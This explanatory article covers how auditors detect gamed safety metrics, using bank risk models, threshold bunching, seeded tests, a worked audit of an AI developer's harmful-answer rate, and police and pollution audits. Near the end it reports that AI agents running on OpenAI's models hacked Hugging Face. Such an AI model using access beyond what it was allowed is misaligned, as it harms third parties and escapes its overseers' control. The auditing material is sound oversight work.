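Banks may use their own models to estimate the risk of their trading, and a lower estimate lets them hold less capital, so they have a reason to underestimate the risk. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for banks, a bank estimates each day a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. The supervisor counts the "exceptions", the days among the last 250 on which the bank lost more than that. An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average. A bank with up to four is in a green zone, where a multiplier in its capital requirement is 1.50. With five to nine it is in an amber zone, where the multiplier rises from 1.70 to 1.92. With ten or more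 it is in a red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00 and the supervisor may also forbid the model. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that there are three zones because no single cut-off keeps the risks of penalizing an accurate model and missing a bad one both low. An accurate model has five or more exceptions in 10.8% of samples, while a bad model, whose losses exceed the estimate on 3% of days, has fewer than five in 12.8%. The guidance therefore tells supervisors to encourage a bank in the amber zone to provide more information before they act.

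Two other features of the rule would suit AI. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing the figures for a bad day. The bank must also document and explain every exception, which gives the supervisor something to investigate.

An AI developer might claim that its model gives a harmful answer in at most one conversation in 10,000. Suppose reviewers read 50,000 randomly chosen conversations and find 12 harmful answers. If the claim were true, they would find no more than five on average. The chance of finding 12 or more when the average is five is about 0.5%, so the claim is probably wrong.

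The claim could be wrong for several innocent reasons. Real users may ask about different things from the test prompts, somebody may have discovered a new jailbreak after the release, or the reviewers may judge harm more strictly than the developer's grader. The reviewers should therefore sort the 12 cases by whether the original tests covered them. If ten of them used a jailbreak that nobody knew of at the time, the claim had gone out of date. But if ten were plain requests of a kind that the developer had reported almost never failing on, somebody needs to examine how it got that result.

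A random sample matters because the number of complaints depends on how easy it is to complain. The comparison also requires fairly common events. If a developer estimates the yearly risk of a catastrophe at one in 10,000, five years without one would fit an estimate of one in 100 nearly as well.

### Results just inside a threshold

When many organisations have to meet the same limit, a tester can compare how many results fall just inside it with how many fall just outside. Suppose the limit is a 5% failure rate. If nobody is aiming at the limit, results in a narrow band around it, say from 4.5% to 5.5%, should fall on each side about equally often. With 18 results in the band and an equal chance of each falling on either side, the probability that 15 or more would be below 5% is 0.4%.

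This pattern shows that organisations respond to the limit, as they are meant to. A developer may have worked on its model until it passed and then stopped, or withheld the versions that failed. It may also have repeated the test until it got a lucky result, or chosen a more lenient grader when its result was close to the limit.

A retest with new prompts helps separate these cases. Suppose the 15 passing systems reported failure rates that average 4.8%, and the tester runs each system on 1,000 new prompts. If the original results were sound, the new average should be within about 0.3 points of 4.8% about 95% of the time. An average of 6% would mean the reported rates were too low as a group, but it wouldn't show which developers were responsible. The tester could then ask each developer for a list of every test it ran, including abandoned ones.

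The comparison says almost nothing about a single developer with a single result of 4.9%. Somebody has to score 4.9%.

### Changed definitions and denominators

A sudden improvement that coincides with a new definition is easy to notice, but to interpret it, the tester needs to measure the same period under both definitions. Suppose a developer reports that its rate of harmful answers has fallen from 4% to 2%, and that it has changed what it counts as harmful. Under the old definition, the new system scores 3.6%. The change in the system accounts for 0.4 points of the 2-point improvement, and the new definition accounts for the other 1.6 points, or 80%.

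Changes to a metric's denominator are harder to notice. A developer might report four harmful answers per 1,000 conversations one year and one per 1,000 "interactions" the next. If it now counts every message as an interaction and a typical conversation has six messages, the new figure equals six harmful answers per 1,000 conversations, so the rate has risen by half. A developer can also shrink the denominator, for instance by dropping the prompts on which its model gave unusable answers.

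Organisations often have good reasons to redefine a metric. OpenAI, for example, began to check its models' actions as well as their words, which makes the test stricter and more relevant. To judge whether a change is gaming, a tester should look at when the organisation decided on it, whether it had already seen the results, and whether it still publishes the old figure (Apple did not when it redefined disengagements). If the old figure no longer exists, the tester can score a sample of a few hundred recorded cases under both definitions.

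Several favourable changes in a row are more suspicious than a single one. If each change were equally likely to raise or lower a score, the chance of five in a row all raising it would be only 1 in 32. But as with one-sided errors, the cause isn't necessarily dishonesty.

### The catch rate on seeded tests

An organisation that reports fewer violations may have a safer system, or its reviewers may be missing more of them. In a seeded test, somebody inserts known violations among the real cases and measures the share that reviewers catch. Dividing the number of real violations the reviewers found by this share gives an estimate of the total number of real violations.

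| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations found | 40 | 24 |
| Seeded violations caught | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |
| Estimated real violations | 50 | 60 |

In this invented example, the reported number fell by 40% while the estimated number rose. The second-quarter estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 seeded cases, and anything from about 45 to 87 is plausible. Neither the tester nor the organisation can therefore say whether violations rose or fell.

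A drop in the catch rate from 80% to 40% is too large to be luck. The reviewers may have been new or overworked, or the second batch of seeded cases may have been harder. Managers may have told the reviewers to close doubtful cases. The tester should read the 30 cases the reviewers missed and ask whether anyone changed the instructions or the time allowed for each case.

A high catch rate can be misleading too. If the same team writes the seeded cases every quarter, reviewers will learn to recognise its style, catch nearly all of them and still miss real violations. It helps if an outsider writes them by altering past real cases, and if the reviewers' managers don't know which ones they are. (The two cheating models that Wu and colleagues made were a seeded test of an indicator, and the same caution applies, because real cheats may be less obvious.)

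### The Price of Gaming in federated learning

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes one number for how easily people can game a metric and another for how much damage they do by gaming it. In federated learning, several organisations, which might be hospitals with patient records, train one shared model without handing over their data. A central server sends the current model to each participant, which trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the model. The server combines these changes and repeats the process. Since the server never sees the data, it has to judge and reward participants by metrics, and participants may try to raise their scores instead of improving the model.

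Kim and colleagues write W for welfare, meaning how well the model does what it is for, and M for the metric that the server sees. Their manipulability index asks how far a single participant can raise the metric without a matching rise in welfare. It is the largest value, over all participants and everything they might do differently, of

[change in M]₊ / ([change in W]₊ + ε)

The subscript ₊ means that a negative change counts as zero, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.01, a participant who raises the metric by 0.04 and welfare by 0.02 scores 0.04/0.03, or about 1.3. One who raises the metric by 0.10 and lowers welfare scores 0.10/0.01, or 10. With ε at 0.001, the second score would be 100, so the index is useful only for comparing rules under the same ε.

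The Price of Gaming is the share of welfare that gaming destroys:

(W when everyone is honest − W with gaming) / W when everyone is honest

A Price of Cooperation does the same for groups of participants who act together. It is the change in welfare they cause divided by the size of the original welfare, and is positive if their cooperation helps.

In a simulation where 30% of participants gamed the metric, welfare fell from 0.952 to 0.325, a Price of Gaming of 0.66. The metric also fell, from 0.952 to 0.358, which any operator would notice, although Kim and colleagues say that the metric and the participation rate still looked healthy.

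The experiment with real images illustrates this better. Thirty participants trained a model to recognise ten kinds of clothing. The public metric covered only five, and the participants who gamed it, again 30%, threw away their data on the other five.

| Accuracy | Everyone honest | 30% gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Five public classes, public test | 86.8% | 97.2% |
| All ten classes | 87.7% | 88.8% |
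| Five other classes, hidden test | 89.8% | 86.2% |

An operator would have seen a large improvement in the public metric and a small one overall, while the model got worse at the five hidden classes. The Price of Gaming is (0.898 − 0.862)/0.898, or 4%, when welfare is defined as accuracy on those five classes. If welfare weighted all ten classes equally, the gaming would have slightly increased it.

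The simulation also shows that the gap between metric and welfare can be a misleading indicator. When the server gave less weight to public tests and more to private ones, the gap shrank from 0.058 to 0.011, but the Price of Gaming rose from 0.64 to 0.68. Participation and average welfare also fell. Stronger penalties reduced the Price of Gaming only from 0.67 to 0.64 across the range the researchers tried.

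To calculate the Price of Gaming, an operator has to know how well the model would have done if everyone had been honest. In practice, the operator would have to compare with an earlier period that it believes was honest, and other things may have changed since. When Kim and colleagues had honest participants add random noise to their updates to protect privacy, the highest noise level lowered welfare from 0.883 to 0.844. Measured against the period without noise, that looks like a Price of Gaming of 4.4%, slightly more than real gaming had caused in the clothing experiment. In another experiment the index was −32%, because an attack happened to counteract a defence that had made the model worse. The researchers rightly attribute the negative value to a poor baseline rather than to any benefit from gaming.

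They also checked whether an auditor who examines only some participants can estimate the index. The auditor had to identify which of six patterns of gaming had a Price of Gaming above 5%. Auditing 10%, 25% or 50% of the participants produced no misses and the same false alarm each time, from a case close to the 5% line. Larger audits reduced the typical error of the estimates from 2.2 points to 0.6. Six patterns are too few to estimate an error rate, and the experiment used a small image model on one computer, so the results don't justify applying the 5% line to a hospital network or a chatbot.

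### How many flags are false alarms

Suppose a regulator applies an indicator to 1,000 organisations, of which 100 game their metrics. The indicator flags 80% of those that game and 10% of the rest, so it flags 80 organisations that are gaming and 90 that aren't. Only 80 of the 170 flags, or 47%, are correct. The indicator is still useful, because a flagged organisation is almost five times as likely to be gaming as an average one, and only 20 of the 830 unflagged organisations are gaming. But a regulator that fined every flagged organisation would fine more honest organisations than dishonest ones.

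The result depends heavily on how common gaming is and on how often the indicator flags honest organisations.

| Organisations that game | Gaming ones flagged | Honest ones flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% |

Nobody knows what share of AI developers game their safety metrics, and the rates at which an indicator flags gamed and honest metrics are rarely available. The Basel rule for checking banks' risk models is a rare case where the equivalent rates have been calculated. The rule counts exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the model's estimate. With a cut-off of five exceptions, it flags 10.8% of accurate models and 56.1% of models that have exceptions on 2% of days. If a tenth of banks used a model of the second kind and the rest had accurate ones, 37% of the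 flags would be correct.

If any single flag counts, using more indicators makes false alarms more common. With seven independent indicators that each flag 10% of honest organisations, 52% of honest organisations would get at least one flag. A regulator that checks all seven and then reports the most striking one is cherry-picking, like a developer that publishes the best of many runs. The regulator should decide beforehand which combination of flags will lead to action.

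Requiring two flags has the opposite effect. Suppose the regulator retests the 170 flagged organisations with a second, independent indicator that has the same error rates. It would flag 64 of the 80 that game and 9 of the 90 that don't, so 88% of the remaining flags would be correct. The regulator would have 73 organisations to audit in detail, but would miss 36 of the 100 that game.

Indicators of gaming are seldom independent. If the held-out prompts are harder than the public ones, a second batch by the same writers will probably be harder too, and an honest developer will be flagged twice for the same reason. A second indicator should therefore use different evidence, such as a seeded test or a comparison with the released system. A flag from either indicator justifies requesting the records behind the reported score, but nobody should accuse the developer of gaming until someone has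 examined them.

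## How to audit a reported safety metric

An auditor checks a suspicious number by going through the records behind it in a set order, because most checks depend on earlier ones. For example, re-scoring conversations is useful only after someone has decided what counts as harmful.

In this invented example, a company announces that its assistant gave harmful answers in 0.5% of 20,000 test conversations, or 100 conversations. The auditor is independent and can see all the records, though this may be hard to arrange in practice.

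### Settling what the company claimed

A reported failure rate of 0.5% across 20,000 conversations could mean several things. It may mean that 100 conversations contained a harmful answer. But if each conversation contains five answers, the company may have found 500 harmful answers among 100,000. Those 500 could come from 400 different conversations, in which case 2% of conversations contained a harmful answer. The mix of prompts matters too. If 100 conversations failed and 15,000 of the 20,000 were about recipes and spreadsheets, the failures probably all came from the other 5,000, where the rate is 2%.

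The auditor writes the claim in full and asks the company to agree to it before anyone opens the records: "In March, version 4.2 of the assistant, with the instructions and filters that customers get, held 20,000 conversations that each began with a request for prohibited help. In 100 of them, at least one answer gave usable help."

The best evidence for this step is the company's definition of harm and its grading instructions, both dated before the test. If the company wrote its definition after seeing the results, it may have chosen one to suit the results. The auditor can still use a late definition but has to disclose its date.

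### Confirming which system the company tested

The log of each conversation should show the model version, the standing instructions and the filters. The auditor compares these with the company's records of what it released to customers. A label such as "assistant-latest" isn't enough to identify the model, because it may have pointed to more than one version during the test.

If the logs contain a safety instruction that customers don't get, the 0.5% may be accurate for the tested system, but customers can't buy that system. The auditor then has to limit the claim to the tested system or ask for a new test.

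### Finding every run

Next, the auditor needs a list of all the runs, including the ones the company abandoned. A list the test team writes from memory isn't enough. Billing records and usage logs are better evidence because people outside the team usually keep them for other reasons.

Here the company lists one run of 20,000 conversations, but the usage log shows 28,600 from the test account in March. An earlier run accounts for 8,000 of the difference. The company stopped that run after its AI grader had flagged 88 conversations, or 1.1%, then revised the grading instructions and started again. The auditor notes the other 600 conversations for later.

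Companies abandon runs for good reasons, such as a software crash, but somebody had already seen the results of this one. Luck can't explain the improvement, because with 20,000 conversations the standard error of a 0.5% rate is only 0.05 percentage points. Publishing the best of ten identical runs would only make a true rate of about 0.58% appear as 0.5%. The logs show the same assistant and the same kind of prompts in both runs, so the grading is the likely cause.

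### Tracing the figure to the raw records

Each raw record contains the whole conversation, the grader's output and the final label. The auditor recounts these records without using the company's summary and looks for duplicates and gaps. This step succeeds if the recount gives exactly 20,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful.

Missing scores often get a default value that nobody notices. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used an AI grader that returned an empty label for 5% of 6,920 responses, and counted those blanks as "false". The paper disclosed this, and it affected a measure of accuracy, not harm. If the company's software did something similar, 1,000 conversations that nobody had scored would count as harmless. If a fifth of them were harmful, the true harm rate would be 1.5%, so somebody has to score them.

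In this audit there are no blanks, and the recount gives 100.

### Scoring a sample again, blind

People have to read some of the conversations, because a metric can be calculated correctly from wrong labels. They should do this without knowing how the company scored each conversation. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) describes a sound procedure. Three experts saw the prompt, the dialogue, the response and the definition of the relevant harm, but not the automated grader's output or one another's labels. The majority label became the reference.

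The auditor should sample the conversations that the company scored as harmful separately from those it scored as harmless. A random sample of 149 from all 20,000 would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 100 scored as harmful. It makes more sense to read all 100, add a random sample of the 19,900 scored as harmless, and shuffle the two together.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) did much the same with its own grader, re-scoring 100 responses that the grader had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. The grader agreed with the human labels on 93% of the 200, but the totals imply that 13 of the 100 "safe" responses were unsafe, while only one of the 100 "unsafe" responses was safe. The researchers describe their published rates of harm as mild underestimates, but the error seems larger than that. If those 100 "safe" responses were typical, a reported rate of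 10% would mean a true rate of about 22%.

Overall agreement is even less informative when harm is rare. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), people judged responses harmful in only 146 of 5,000 decisions. The automated grader caught about 70 of these and raised roughly 230 false alarms. It was right about 94% of the time, but a program that always answered "harmless" would have been right 97% of the time. An auditor should therefore report missed harm and false alarms separately.

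Some disagreements don't show that either side is wrong. For *IndicSafe* (2026), eighteen bilingual annotators re-scored 3,000 outputs, 5% of the total. Their agreement with the AI grader, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.64. It rose to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. *IndicSafe* attributes many of the differences to borderline cases, although such a small rise suggests that many others have a different cause. It helps if the auditor counts clear errors and borderline cases separately and lets the company contest individual decisions.

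### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n records contains none of the wrong ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one when 2% are wrong, the auditor needs

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3,

which means 149 records. This assumes that the reviewers recognise every wrong label they see. If they recognise only four in five, the auditor needs 186.

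A sample of 149 can show whether a set of records is badly wrong, but it is much too small to check this claim. If the company had wrongly scored 2% of the 19,900 "harmless" conversations, it would have missed 398 harmful ones, and the true rate would be 2.5%, five times the published rate. Wrongly scoring just 0.5% would double the rate, and a sample of 149 has only a 53% chance of including even one of these errors.

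The table shows what the auditor could conclude if the reviewers found no missed harm. It assumes that all 100 conversations the company scored as harmful really were.

| "Harmless" conversations checked, none wrong | Highest share that could be wrong (95% confidence) | Highest true rate of harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
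| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Estimating an error rate takes more records than detecting an error, because a single wrong record proves that errors exist but gives little idea of how many. If reviewers find three wrong labels in 149, the best estimate is 2%, but anything from about 0.4% to 5.8% is plausible. To estimate a 2% error rate to within one percentage point either way, the auditor needs

1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² = 753 records.

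Getting within half a point takes four times as many, or about 3,000.

The auditor settles on a sample of 600 conversations that the company judged harmless. Reviewers find that three of these are harmful, and that four of the 100 the company judged harmful are harmless. Scaling up from three in 600 gives an estimate of about 100 missed conversations in all, so the estimated rate of harmful conversations is (96 + 100)/20,000, or about 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.6% to 1.9%. This is close to the 1.1% from the abandoned run, so the revised grading instructions probably made the grader miss about half of the harmful conversations.

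### Repeating part of the test

To check whether the assistant produces such answers at the reported rate, the auditor has to run part of the test again, a step known as re-performance, because re-scoring old conversations can't show this.

The auditor draws 2,000 of the original prompts at random, sends them to the version identified in the logs, and has the same reviewers score the answers blind. If the published rate of 0.5% is right, the reviewers should find about 10 harmful conversations, and rarely fewer than 4 or more than 17. If the re-scored rate of 1% is right, they should find about 20. They find 22, and the chance of finding 22 or more at a true rate of 0.5% is less than one in a thousand.

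If a repeat test gives a different result, the company is not necessarily at fault. The assistant may have changed since March, or the auditor may have sent the prompts without the usual instructions. If the company has deleted the old version, nobody can repeat the test, and the auditor should say so in the opinion rather than test a newer version and treat the two as the same.

### Looking for incidents that nobody counted

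Every check so far, except the one on the usage log, started from conversations the company had chosen to keep. A random sample of those, however large, can reveal wrong labels but not conversations that never reached the results file. To find the missing conversations, the auditor has to start from a record that existed before anyone decided what to count.

The test software had dropped the 600 unexplained conversations in the usage log from the final run as "timeouts". That may have been an innocent default, but conversations that time out tend to be long, and a long conversation gives an assistant more chances to go wrong. Reviewers read all 600 and find 45 harmful ones. Including them brings the estimate to about 241 harmful conversations in 20,600, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 2.1%.

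The auditor should also search support tickets, complaints and internal incident reports, which may reveal a kind of harm that the test didn't cover. These records can't change the 0.5%, which describes only the test conversations. But if customers repeatedly complain about dangerous medical advice and the test contained no medical prompts, readers should be told this alongside the figure.

The reviewers have now read about 3,300 conversations. At two minutes per conversation, three reviewers who each read all of them would need about 330 hours in total.

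### Writing an opinion that states its limits

The auditor could write: "The records do not support a rate of 0.5%. We estimate that version 4.2 gave harmful answers in 1.2% of 20,600 test conversations in March (95% interval 0.8% to 2.1%), using the company's definition of harm. We relied on the company's usage log to identify its test runs. We did not assess whether the prompts resemble real use. This opinion lapses when the company changes the model, its instructions or its filters."

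The last sentence follows advice from Brundage and colleagues, who warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

Even if reviewers had found nothing wrong, the auditor's opinion would need limits. With a clean sample of 600, the auditor could say that the records are consistent with a rate of 0.5% and that a rate above about 1% is unlikely. Calling the assistant "safe" would go far beyond the evidence. If the company had refused to hand over its usage log, the auditor could confirm the recount but not that the company had disclosed every run, and would need to tell readers this.

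### An audit of police crime records

HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014), a report by the official police inspectorate, describes an audit of this kind covering all 43 police forces in England and Wales. The forces themselves recorded the crimes that the public reported, and they had been under pressure for years to show that crime was falling. The audit aimed to establish how far the public could trust the resulting figures.

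HMIC's most important decision was to sample incidents by their "opening code", the label, such as burglary, that a call-handler gives an incident when somebody calls the police. An officer may later decide that no crime took place and close it as a "suspicious incident". Sampling by opening code meant that a burglary the police had wrongly closed could still turn up in the sample.

HMIC also chose a period, the twelve months to 31 October 2013, that ended before it announced the inspection, so forces could not improve their records in preparation. The auditors took a three-day course on the recording rules, and an expert from outside the audit team reviewed their results. Forces could dispute individual decisions, but HMIC made the final decision.

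The main sample contained 6,880 crimes that the police should have recorded. HMIC had oversampled rare crimes such as robbery, so it weighted the results to represent all crime. It estimated that forces had recorded 81%, with a margin of error of two percentage points. The other 19% amounted to more than 800,000 crimes a year.

| Crimes that the police should have recorded | Share they did record |
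|---|---|
| All crimes in the main sample | 81% |
| Violence | 67% |
| Sexual offences | 74% |
| Criminal damage | 86% |
| Burglary | 89% |
| Reports made directly to a crime-recording centre | 98% |
| Reports on separate computer systems, often in specialist units | 55% |

HMIC found that 96% of the crime records it checked had the right classification, but about one crime in five had no record. An auditor who had sampled only recorded crimes would have missed the unrecorded ones and concluded that the data was mostly accurate.

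Forces could also cancel a crime after recording it. HMIC reviewed 3,246 of these decisions and judged 664 wrong, including more than 200 on reports of rape.

Even this audit couldn't check every report. About 92% of recorded crime arrived through routes that HMIC could check, but HMIC points out that this isn't the same as 92% of reported crime, because a route that loses most of its reports will look unimportant in the records. One inspector happened to be at a police counter when a woman reported the theft of her phone, her handbag and £40. The clerk told her that nobody would record a crime unless she could produce the phone's serial number, which the rules don't require. HMIC would have had no way of knowing about her report if the inspector hadn't been there.

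HMIC also sampled few of the incidents that forces had opened as antisocial behaviour. An earlier audit suggested that only about 3% of them should have been recorded as crimes, and checking something that rare would have taken a larger sample than HMIC had the resources for. A later inspection suggests that the small sample mattered. *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published by the same inspectorate under its newer name, HMICFRS, reports that forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in incidents that they closed as antisocial behaviour against a particular person.

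The sample was too small to also judge individual forces. Estimating each force's accuracy to within five percentage points takes about 290 crimes per force, or roughly 12,400 for all 43, using the usual formula and HMIC's working assumption that forces got 75% of cases right. HMIC had planned for about 6,000 in total.

HMIC had stronger evidence that the numbers were wrong than it had about the causes. It attributed most of the failures to poor supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. It looked for hard evidence of dishonest manipulation and found relatively little, although several forces admitted that pressure to perform had distorted recording in the past. In one force, a senior officer who was worried about the number of burglaries and robberies had told staff to investigate such reports before recording them. In an online survey, about a fifth of respondents with recording duties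 said they had recently felt pressure not to record a crime, but respondents were self-selected, so the true share may be quite different.

The audits seem to have worked. *What we found*, a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, describes regular outside audits as a key reason that recording improved, and all nine police forces the regulator spoke to agreed. The estimated share of crimes that the police recorded rose from 80.5% in 2014 to 92.4% in the 2021–22 inspections. But improvements don't always last. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of crimes in 2016 and 85.6% a few years later.

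HMICFRS reports a newer figure of 94.8% for 2023–25 and presents it as a rise of 14.3 points since 2014. The Office for Statistics Regulation says the two figures are not comparable because the government changed the counting rules in 2023. For example, under the current rules, when a victim reports stalking and another crime by the same person, the police usually record only one of them. Such a change could raise the measured share even if police work did not improve.

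### When the audit itself is wrong

An auditor's software can fail in ways that don't show in the final numbers. In *Auditing the Audit*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) document five kinds of failure from their own audit. To check whether safety benchmarks measure what they should, they edited test questions and looked at whether a model's score changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. They applied this method to five benchmarks and two fairly small open models, with 200 questions from each benchmark.

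In the first failure, an edit never reached the model. The researchers' software was supposed to relabel the answer options, but one file prepared the edited questions and another prepared the text that the researchers scored. A check of the first file suggested that almost every edit had worked, but in the scored text, none of the relabelling had worked on two of the benchmarks. Something similar could happen in the invented audit. The auditor might reword 2,000 prompts to see whether the assistant has merely learned the originals, but the software might still send the originals. The new results would then match the old ones, and the auditor would wrongly clear the company.

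A reported score also depends on how software reads the model's answers. An early version of one scoring system searched the model's text for a recognisable answer. For one model on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it found an answer in only 44% of the responses and counted the rest as wrong. Any edit that changed how the model phrased its answers would then seem to change how truthful they were.

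Third, the scoring may not follow the benchmark's own rules. CrowS-Pairs gives a model two sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The scoring software counted the more stereotyped sentence as correct, so a score of 99% looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model had almost always preferred the stereotype.

Another scoring error is more worrying because Li and colleagues introduced it while fixing the first failure. Their new scorer for ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic text, looked for two possible answers among the model's 50 most likely words or word fragments. Usually neither was there, so the scorer defaulted to the more common answer, and superficial edits appeared to have exactly zero effect. Li and colleagues noticed the error only when they inspected individual outputs.

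The fourth failure is a faulty margin of error. When an auditor compares original and edited versions of the same questions, the calculation has to keep each pair together. Li and colleagues' early software drew the two sets separately, which made the margins too wide. Their evidence for this failure is the weakest of the five, because it comes mainly from a model they later dropped and they have no direct comparison of the margins before and after the repair.

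In the fifth, the calculation is right but the interpretation is wrong. BBQ tests for social bias, and a fair model should give the same answer when the question mentions a different social group. One model's answers didn't change at all. The researchers' measure rewarded change, so it made the benchmark look broken, although the same result could mean the model was perfectly fair. The model also answered only 34% of the three-option questions correctly, so it may have been guessing.

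Li and colleagues then put all ten combinations of model and benchmark through six checks. None qualified as confirmed evidence, but none could have, because two of the checks were only proposals. The result therefore gives no reason to distrust the benchmarks. The study covered only two models and used one team's software, so it can't show how common these failures are, but it does show that each can happen to people who are looking for them.

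The paper recommends that auditors publish a history of their own mistakes. For each mistake, they should give an identifier and type, when and how they found it, which results it affected, and what a reader would have seen. They should also say whether an earlier repair introduced it, how they fixed it and tested the fix, how much the headline number changed, and whether any problem remains. This seems worthwhile, since readers otherwise can't tell whether the auditors checked their own work carefully.

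An auditor can also run a seeded test on the audit itself, in this case by slipping 20 clearly harmful conversations, labelled harmless, into the 600 before review. If the final results don't show about 20 extra errors, either the reviewers or the software missed them. (The auditor has to remove the planted cases before estimating anything.)

### What hashes and signed logs prove

An auditor who arrives months after a test needs to check whether anyone has edited the records since. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, helps with this because changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the company gives an outsider the hash of its results file on 31 March, the auditor can recalculate the hash in June and compare the two. A match shows that the file has not changed since 31 March.

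A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file, since only someone with the right secret key could have produced the signature. In a log, each new entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that nobody can remove an entry from the middle unnoticed. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes combining such tools for AI systems. A company would submit a bundle of hashed and timestamped evidence, a certificate would refer to the hash of the complete audit file, and anyone could recalculate the hashes.

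These methods work only if somebody outside the company holds a copy of the hash. A company that keeps both the file and its hash can change the file, calculate a new hash and replace the old one. It can rebuild a whole log in the same way. A signature doesn't prevent this if the company controls the signing key.

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed, but the file may have been wrong from the start. Saparning therefore goes too far when it also argues that requiring properly hashed evidence prevents "paper compliance and metric gaming". In the invented audit, every hash could have matched because the results file would have been exactly the one the company produced in March, with about 100 harmful conversations under the wrong label and 600 missing.

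Timestamped hashes don't prove that a record is complete. A company could run ten tests, hash all ten results files and later reveal only the best one, with a valid timestamp. To make this harder, the company could register each run with an outsider before it starts and number the runs in sequence. If the company registered runs 1 to 10 and produces only run 7, the auditor can ask for the other nine. The register wouldn't include runs that the company never registered, so the auditor would still have to compare it with the usage log and the computing bills.

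## Who audits, with what access and under what duties

The usage log and the computing bills belong to the company, so an auditor can check anything against them only if the company hands them over. An auditor may also hesitate to report a discrepancy if the same company decides who gets next year's contract. How far outsiders can trust an audit therefore depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor can see and who controls publication.

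### Four kinds of auditor

| | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company | The company's board | Nearly everything, in principle | The company |
| Hired auditor | The company | The company | What the contract allows | Often the company, through a right of consent |
| Independent evaluator | Donors or another outside source | Usually the company, since it grants access | What the company agrees to show | The evaluator, apart from redactions |
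| Regulator | The public or an industry levy | The law | Whatever the law lets it demand | The regulator, within confidentiality rules |

These are typical arrangements, and real ones are often mixtures.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI developers set up internal audit departments like those of banks and listed companies. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, not to the managers whose work they examine. They could audit at three levels. Model-level audits would cover refusal systems and whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid. System-level audits would cover matters such as logging and incident response, and governance-level audits would cover who can approve or override a release.

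Checking a published refusal rate would be a model-level audit, which Gomez and colleagues rate as the most expensive kind and the quickest to go out of date. They cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would examine roughly one release in three. A company could get the necessary expertise by employing a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The internal auditor's main advantage is access, because an employee can look up an abandoned test run without negotiating for permission. But the findings go to the board, which may never tell customers that a published number was wrong.

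An outside auditor hired by an AI company still depends on that company. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, describes a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic also said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

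Independent evaluators avoid the problem of the fee, but they still depend on the company for access. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Reuters story, the evaluators planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They also said that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this risk had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

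A regulator can audit a company without being invited. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner. But Brundage and colleagues warn against relying entirely on governments to have the necessary expertise, staff and speed.

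### Changing who pays: the Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Many polluting plants there must have outside auditors measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised test of a different system, conducted with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

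The new rules changed several things at once:

- Plants no longer picked their auditors, who were instead assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, fixed in advance and high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the readings, without warning the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

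The researchers also had readings repeated at plants under the old rules to check how truthful the ordinary audits were. Ordinary auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the repeated readings showed that 59% did. A large number of the reported readings fell just below the limit, a pattern used as an indicator of threshold gaming.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the reductions came mostly from the plants that polluted most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which may explain why the worst polluters responded most.

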